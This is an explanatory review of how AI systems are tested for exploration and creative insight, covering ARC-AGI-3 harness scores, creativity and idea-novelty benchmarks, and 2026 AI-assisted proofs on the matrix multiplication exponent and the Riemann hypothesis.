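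Astra's notes show how it reached this result. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that rotate and change length, it used a shorthand it made up for the game to record which cell to click for each control, how long each part was, and what order to move them in. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze in tu93, then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw. The organisers point out that their human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

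Counting actions leaves out the cost of the thinking between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The gap between the harnesses persisted in later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores that the organisers released in December, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores.

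| Model | Month | Standard harness | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. Faisal confirms that the higher scores of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra came from provider adapters. Fable 5.2's presumably did too.

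The test is therefore saturated for the strongest models with their own context management, but it still separates them in the standard harness. Many smaller models still score very low. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on the games. A model that can infer a rule from given examples evidently can't always gather the examples itself.

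Developers have also had the 25 public games since March, and could have trained their models on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes that developers did something like this, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of the test. It made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones to limit the problem. Even so, a score from November is weaker evidence of how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of environment than the same score would have been in March.

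### Was it memory or exploration?

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, and in both it had to discover the rules by acting. It evidently could find out what it needed to know, and much of the difference between its scores came from failing to keep or reuse what it had found. Its score of 62.7% therefore doesn't measure how well it explores.

Better memory also improves exploration, because an agent that remembers which guesses it has ruled out can choose a more informative next move. The gain from better memory therefore doesn't show that memory was the only obstacle. In OpenAI's July experiment, preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised the older model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, whereas Astra scored nearly 100% on the harder private games with similar help. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin,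 2026) is therefore only partly right. The harness accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but the higher score also depended on the model.

The July experiment also clarifies what the official harness removed. After each action, the harness discarded the private reasoning behind it. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to interpret the game afresh every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit, and some games run to hundreds of grids. ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra, which matters because OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure.

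The two harnesses differ in more than one respect, so the cause of the gap is unclear. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of preserving reasoning and condensing the history, and ARC Prize's provider adapter also does both. One row in the table for Astra suggests that hidden reasoning may not be the main factor. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the visible history could explain that increase. Runs that changed one setting at a time would show how much each one contributes.

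Training may matter too, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. The standard harness removes something the models have learned to rely on. Consistent with this, models playing invented text games did better in their developers' harnesses than in OpenCode.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider adapter is closer to how people use the models. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different ones. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems the best solution.

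Results from harnesses built for the games are harder to interpret. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much more consistent results with a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. Together they reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. This shows that models from before September could solve many of the public games with the right harness, but it doesn't show how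 Schema would do on the private games, which are harder.

The competition agents have to run offline on limited hardware, so their builders use openly available models. The winning agent, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then writes the result to a file. The files hold confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and they remain available when the context window fills up. The system has no separately trained exploration strategy, so plain files can evidently support a good deal of exploration if the agent uses them to record what it has tested.

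Builders have had mixed results with hand-written exploration rules. ARC Prize describes one June prizewinner that clicked first on small shapes in rare colours, which looked like buttons, and stopped clicking on types of object that never reacted. Tufa Labs, which also won that round, found that its hand-made tools worsened the model's performance, so it let the model write its own code instead.

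### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. It describes the test as tightly bounded, with games that always respond to the same action in the same way and have a definite goal to discover. It also says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Those limits matter especially for exploration. In a game where nothing is random, one try is enough to learn what a button does in a given state, so an agent never has to choose between testing something new and rechecking an old result, a choice it did face in the simulated protein laboratory. A player can also recover from a wrong move by restarting the level or, in some games, using an undo button, whereas an agent exploring a company's live database could delete something it can't restore.

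A game also ends when the player reaches the goal, so there is always something definite to find. A model could score 100% and still be unable to investigate why a product isn't selling, where it would have to decide for itself which questions are worth asking and when it has learned enough.

### Separating exploration from the rest

ARC-AGI-3 gives one score for four components, so measuring exploration alone requires a different design. Three other tests measure it by changing who explores, checking what the agent learned, or counting what it found.

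Theory of Space tests how well a model learns a layout under two conditions. In one, the model decides where to go and look. In the other, it receives the observations of a scripted explorer, a program that searches by a fixed routine. Suppose a model answered 70% of questions about the layout correctly after the script's tour and 50% after its own. The 20-point gap would come mainly from where the model chose to look, since its ability to interpret what it sees is the same in both conditions. If it scored 50% both times, its exploration would be as good as the script's, and the remaining errors would have other causes.

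The same comparison would be possible on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize has published all 342 human playthroughs of the public games. A researcher could show an agent the opening moves of a person who went on to solve the game, and then let the agent take over. If the agent finished levels it couldn't finish alone, exploration was probably the obstacle. The recording would have to stop before the end of the first level, or it would also reveal the goal.

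Task2Quiz gives the agent a task and then asks it questions about the environment. For example, an agent that has to fetch a key from a kitchen drawer might go straight to the right drawer and succeed, but be unable to answer any questions about the other rooms. Another might search the whole house and run out of time, but know where everything is. The second agent would score higher on the quiz despite failing the task.

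A low quiz score doesn't always mean the agent is bad at exploring. An agent that will never return to the house has no reason to look around it. The agent may also have seen the answer and forgotten it, so the quiz measures memory as well as exploration.

Exploration Checkpoint Coverage avoids the questions. The researchers mark certain key states of an environment in advance, such as opening a cupboard or entering a room, and count how many of them the agent reaches:

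coverage = key states reached / all key states

An agent that reaches 6 of 20 key states has a coverage of 30%. Coverage depends only on what the agent did, so a poor memory for what it saw doesn't directly lower the score. But coverage doesn't measure whether the agent understood what it found, and an agent can score well by looking everywhere even when that wastes time, as o1-mini did in the grids of rooms.

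With this kind of measure, *Look Before You Leap* showed that training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks made it explore less, probably because the training rewarded it for finishing the task but not for anything it learned along the way. A developer who tracked only task success during training could miss this change.

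## Creative insight: tests of original ideas

An agent that explores thoroughly can still get stuck if all its ideas are variations of one idea. People often call this a lack of creativity, but researchers use that word for at least three different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Variety, novelty and insight

Variety is how much the answers in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much an answer differs from what already exists, such as the published literature or a model's training data. Psychologists use "insight" to mean a sudden change in how someone sees a problem, after which the solution is easy.

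In a classic insight puzzle, a person has to fix a candle to a wall using some matches and a box of drawing pins. Many people try to pin or glue the candle there directly. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle on it, which requires seeing the box as a shelf and not just as a container. Suggesting ten kinds of glue shows variety but no insight, while someone who remembers the solution from a textbook gets it right without insight or novelty.

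Novelty is easy to achieve if the answer doesn't have to make sense. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) therefore treats creativity as a trade-off between novelty and appropriateness.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

In the alternative uses test, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical use for a brick and a paperweight as a more creative one. Raters then score the answers. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), they scored originality, surprise and usefulness. The number of uses listed is a useful measure for people but means little for a model, which will write as many as the prompt requests.

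In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by looking up how similar each pair of words is, based on the company they keep in a large collection of text:

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all 45 pairs)

"Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart in meaning than "shoes" and "soccer". A list of words with an average similarity of 0.2 scores 80, close to the average of 80.86 for the 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data.

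The remote associates test comes closest to measuring insight. A person sees three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Each item has one correct answer, and people often report that it comes to them suddenly.

Models do well on the open-ended tests. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, though the best people still scored higher. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025 on the ten-word task. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models,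 ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and found that larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns.

How chatbots compare with people can depend on the time and instructions people get. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, chatbots had a higher average score than people on the alternative uses task. They also had a clear lead when only each participant's best answer counted, but that lead disappeared when people had more time and better instructions.

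A model can also score high with little variety between its lists, because the test scores each list separately. It could give the same high-scoring list every time without lowering its average. GPT-4 had the highest average in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' main comparison, yet 70% of its lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

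Published answers can also inflate scores. Researchers have used the same few objects for decades, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that chatbots may be drawing on test materials they have seen online. A model that learned "paperweight" from a scoring guide would get credit for originality for recalling it. The problem is worst for remote associates, because a model that has read an item and its answer doesn't need to find the link. Solving an open problem is better evidence of insight, because the model had no answer to recall.

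The ten-word task has no answer key, but a short program with the table of word similarities could find a high-scoring list. Psychologists trust the task because people who do well on it tend to do well on other creativity tests and on insight problems. That link may not hold for models. GPT-4 beat the average person at naming unrelated words, but human writers scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured the range of meanings in film synopses and haikus.

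### Ten answers to one question

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of a model's answers by giving it the same prompt ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Its 1,100 prompts each have many acceptable answers. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

Two answers count as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. A small model trained on 1,000 pairs labelled by people classifies each pair of answers as distinct or not. Its labels matched people's on 79% of 100 new pairs according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between the models being tested mean little.

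The benchmark also has a usefulness score, in which another model rates each answer from 1 to 10 and repeats count as zero. Later answers count for less, because a user may stop before reading them. Each one has 0.8 times the weight of the one before. Suppose a model gives three answers, an 8, a repeat and a 6:

usefulness = (8 × 1 + 0 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.64) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 4.9

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
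|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models gave more varied answers than large ones from the same family, but this didn't always make the small models more useful. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had a lower usefulness score than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor.

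For comparison, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 prompts the team had written. When asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while the five GPT-4o answers shown in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. This compares eight people with one model asked several times. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably keep recommending the same car too.

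Telling models to be original had little effect. Showing them their earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, and brought three leading models of the time up to about the same variety as the eight people. Much of the repetition therefore came from generating answers without the earlier ones in context. An agent whose harness keeps a list of ideas it has tried should repeat itself less, at least for short lists.

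### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models instead of one may add less variety than expected. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means the same. For a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

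Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about 8 different models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, the number would be 1.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. They reproduced the basic measurement but questioned what it means. They asked for metaphors on twelve topics, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of time metaphors, rivers and weavers. The re-test found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with rivers in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time and weavers in only 13.6%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics.

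The more serious objection is that answers to unrelated prompts are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be much more similar. Jiang and colleagues noted a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated prompts, although they call this a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that shared a prompt but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggests.

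Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also tried different prompts. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The estimated number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. This fits the NoveltyBench result that asking for originality does little by itself.

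### Tasks where originality can be counted

Nobody can check a model's metaphor against everything the model has read to see whether it is original. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* by inventing small tasks and training models on them, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. One task imitates wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the punchline connects two otherwise unrelated words.

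The actual task uses abstract symbols, but it works the same way with words. Suppose BANK is linked to river, money and blood, and BAT is linked to cave, cricket and vampire. The model trains on these examples:

- river, money, BANK
- money, blood, BANK
- cave, cricket, BAT
- cricket, vampire, BAT

It then has to produce new triples of the same kind. Suppose it writes ten:

| Output | Times | Counts towards the score? |
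|---|---|---|
| Copies of training examples | 5 | No, not original |
| river, cricket, BANK | 1 | No, cricket isn't linked to BANK |
| river, blood, BANK | 3 | Once, since the rest are repeats |
| cave, vampire, BAT | 1 | Once |

score = different outputs that are correct and original / all outputs = 2/10 = 20%

Changing the training method improved scores the most. A language model normally learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. When Nagarajan and colleagues also trained Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, to predict all parts of the triple at once, its score rose nearly fivefold on this task and on a related one about finding triangles in a network. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence together, scored up to five times higher than ordinary models of similar size. The ordinary models lost points mostly for copying training examples.

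The likely reason is that the model has to choose the link word first, even though it writes that word last. In normal training, "river, money" comes before "BANK", so the model learns to find what the two words have in common. It doesn't practice choosing BANK and then picking two words to go with it, and instead has to learn pair by pair which words can follow which. This takes far more examples, because 10 link words connected to 20 words each give 200 links but almost 4,000 such pairs.

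Adding random characters in front of each training example also helped. When the model received new random characters, it produced varied triples even if it always chose the most likely next token. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless characters have this effect, and the method requires training the model with them.

These results are strong evidence about a narrow kind of novelty, namely new combinations of known links. In two other tasks, the models had to construct new patterns that followed a rule, and training on several tokens at once also helped. None of the tasks covers ideas that change the rules, and the researchers didn't test models that reason before answering. They argue that a method that fails on such simple tasks is bound to fail on harder ones. That claim is probably too strong for current agents, which can list possible combinations, check them and discard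 repeats.

### Research ideas on paper

Research proposals are a more realistic test, but they can't be scored exactly, so experts have to judge them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each on ways of prompting language models, for example to make them more factual. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

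The experts rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. This difference held up in three statistical analyses. They rated the AI proposals slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but either of these differences could be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, points out that the agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted only its top-ranked ones, while each person wrote only one. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was roughly typical of their work. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to sort ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56%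 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Only about 200 ideas in each set of 4,000 were clearly different from the rest, even though the agent had seen the titles of its earlier ideas and been told not to repeat them. This method worked for eight answers in NoveltyBench, but it was not enough for thousands of ideas.

### The same ideas after the experiments

A proposal can sound original and still not work. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

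| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated both groups similarly on code quality and on how closely they followed the original idea.

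The AI ideas' novelty ratings fell by a full point after testing, although running an experiment can't make an idea less new. The first ratings may partly have reflected how new the proposals sounded. A finished paper also makes it easier to see what a method does and how close it is to earlier work.

This is good evidence that experts overrated proposals from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that model was released in June 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

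### Newer tests of research ideas

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in November 2026. Agents built on these models read only literature published through 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. The researchers then checked how much the proposals overlapped with papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals' ideas overlapped with those papers only 18% as much as the papers overlapped with one another.

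An original idea might not resemble any human paper, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the proposals were bad. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. The AI proposals scored 39 out of 100 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) and largest for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that matched no human paper scored even lower on expected success, at 47, so most of them were probably not good ideas that human researchers had missed.

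The AI proposals were compared here with published papers, a higher standard than the ideas researchers wrote within ten days for the 2024 study, which may be why the result seems to reverse the earlier one. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so some may have marked a proposal down for that reason. In a small check in the 2024 study, experts did no better than chance at identifying AI-written ideas. The six models included small and inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

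The models seem to struggle most with finding a good approach to a problem. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), research agents tried to arrive at the ideas in human papers. Their best attempts fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method. IdeaTaste found a similar pattern. In one example, a human paper and two AI proposals all addressed the delay when a model has to load parts of itself from slower memory. The human researchers trained the model to reuse parts that were already loaded, and one AI proposal suggested the same thing. The other left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need. Both approaches could be reasonable, so an idea that differs from the human paper's isn't always worse.

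AI systems show a similar weakness in economics research. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 29% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to execution and most of the rest to the ideas. Idea quality and execution quality had almost no correlation (0.098), so a system that carries out research well may not have good ideas.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested ideas, rather than predicting their success, by having models write and run the code. When GPT-5 did this, between 42% and 78% of other models' ideas ran successfully, depending on the task and which model proposed them. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B beat the starting solution on both tasks, which involved training language models. This shows that a model can find a useful improvement by trying many ideas, but not that its typical idea is good. Automatic testing is practical only where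 an experiment takes few resources and has a clear score.

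## Creative insight: discoveries and research judgement

Most tests of original ideas depend on a rater's opinion or on an answer that the model may already have read. Solving an open problem avoids both weaknesses, because there is no published answer to recall and the correctness of a proof isn't a matter of opinion. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is the best evidence so far that a model can have an important new idea. But a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts it took, how much people helped, or whether it came from a new idea or a very wide search.

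### What a proof can show

Many of the 2026 proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that statement is often only a few lines long.

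Experts can miss errors that such a check would catch. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. They retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

It is harder to be sure that a model had never seen any part of an answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, raised questions over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A search of the published literature can't settle such questions.

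A new answer can also come from familiar methods. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that extended his own work. His first reaction was that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew its techniques, at least collectively. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque because it went from the problem statement to the key construction in a "leap of intuition", without explaining the step he would have needed explained.

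### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, it said, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

The next release, on 6 October, did include a count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. The full solutions were about 6% of all the problems attempted.

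The failures don't make the successful proofs any less original. Guessing can get a multiple-choice question right, but it will practically never produce a long proof. The failures do matter when an agent needs an idea for one particular problem. Someone who picked one of the 4,000 problems in advance would have had about a one in 17 chance of getting a full solution.

How much people contributed is less clear. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so in most cases outsiders can't check whether the prompt suggested an approach. People can also help by choosing among answers. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a model's attempts at all ten problems in a challenge written by outside experts. For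 some of these problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of the October results concerns how fast a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Splitting a large matrix into four blocks, and then splitting each block again, repeats the saving at every level. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.81 operations instead of n³, where 2.81 is log 7 / log 2.

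The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be lower than 2, because the product has n² entries.

| Date | ω is at most | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven multiplications |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's "laser method" |
| 1990 | 2.376 | A stronger laser method with a new starting point |
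| 2026, before OpenAI | 2.371 | Refinements of the 1990 method |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

The laser method starts from a calculation that takes few operations and contains many small matrix multiplications. The aim is to merge these into one big multiplication. But they share some of their variables, and an index that numbers the rows in one may number the columns in another, so they can't be merged directly. Strassen got around this by discarding enough of them that the rest no longer shared variables.

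Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, argues that the heart of OpenAI's proof is a way to keep the pieces, and formulates it as the "untwisting lemma". If the small multiplications are identical apart from their labels, the lemma allows them to be merged even when the labels conflict. The extra cost is too small to affect the exponent. Li shows the benefit on the calculation that Strassen himself used in 1987, which has an adjustable size q:

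discarding pieces: 4 × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³

merging pieces: 2^ω × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³

The right-hand side measures how much computation is used, and the left-hand side measures how much matrix multiplication it provides. If ω is above 2, then 2^ω is more than 4, so merging provides more matrix multiplication for the same computation. The first formula gives its best bound, Strassen's 2.479, when q = 5. With q = 3, the second becomes 6^ω ≤ 64, so ω is below 2.322. Applying the lemma once to an example from 1987 therefore gives a better bound than any that researchers obtained with the laser method in the next four decades.

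The lemma combines the pieces with a polynomial multiplication whose terms act as numbered slots, and each piece gets its own slot number c. The proof takes each term that combines power j of one polynomial with power k of the other and multiplies it by λ^((j + k − c)²). As λ shrinks to zero, every term disappears except those where j + k = c, so each piece ends up in its own slot.

Other mathematicians point to the same step. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) call a separation principle for blocks with shared variables a central ingredient of the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new tools in the October results, notes that older techniques keep at most one block per shared variable, while the separation principle keeps them all.

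Li also describes the step as an asymmetric version of Strassen's laser method, so the model built on an existing method. The step still fits what psychologists call insight well, because seeing an old obstacle in a new way made a large improvement easy.

The order of OpenAI's three preprints supports this reading. The first used a more elaborate version of the laser method and improved the record only slightly, much as human researchers had done for decades. The second introduced the separation step and reached 2.258, and the third applied that step to ordinary polynomial multiplication and reached 9/4. This looks more like a change of approach than a search through variations of one method, although the preprints include only attempts that worked.

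### Where the 9/4 comes from

OpenAI's proof showed that faster methods exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm by extending a construction from OpenAI's proof that gets three polynomial products from one multiplication.

Suppose a polynomial A has to be multiplied by four others, P₁ to P₄. Instead of doing four multiplications, the algorithm multiplies A by three differences and adds the results, after shifting the second and third by powers of the variable z:

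A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

The terms in the middle cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ and z³AP₄ don't overlap, so the algorithm can read off AP₁ and then use the three differences to work out the other products. This gives four products from three multiplications. The algorithm also fits part of a fifth product into the gap between AP₁ and z³AP₄.

In general, c multiplications give c + 2 complete or partial products. The price is that the polynomials being multiplied get slightly longer. Without the extra product in the gap, that price would cancel the saving. With it, Pass can get as close as desired to this exponent:

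(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is below the old record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 3/2, so the value approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm is useless in practice because it saves work only on matrices far larger than any that people multiply.

In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the result from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic) and to rectangular matrices. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. They also proved that these ingredients can't bring ω below 9/4.

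On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove a limit on how far these networks can be compressed. Repeated compression would break that limit, so the faster algorithm can't exist.

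Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, so the model wasn't repeating the prevailing opinion. But as of 30 November, Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed this second proof, so the evidence for a particular new idea is stronger for the October result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they are all on its centre line. Until October 2026, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers excluded them from a quarter of the strip.

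Leech and colleagues rate the significance of that result as unprecedented. On its originality, they quote one reaction, "nothing much", and note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The importance of a result is therefore a poor guide to how new the idea behind it is.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found while working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

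This proof took more than one prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work himself, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, which may have been a real insight, but Alpöge, a specialist, had already chosen where to look.

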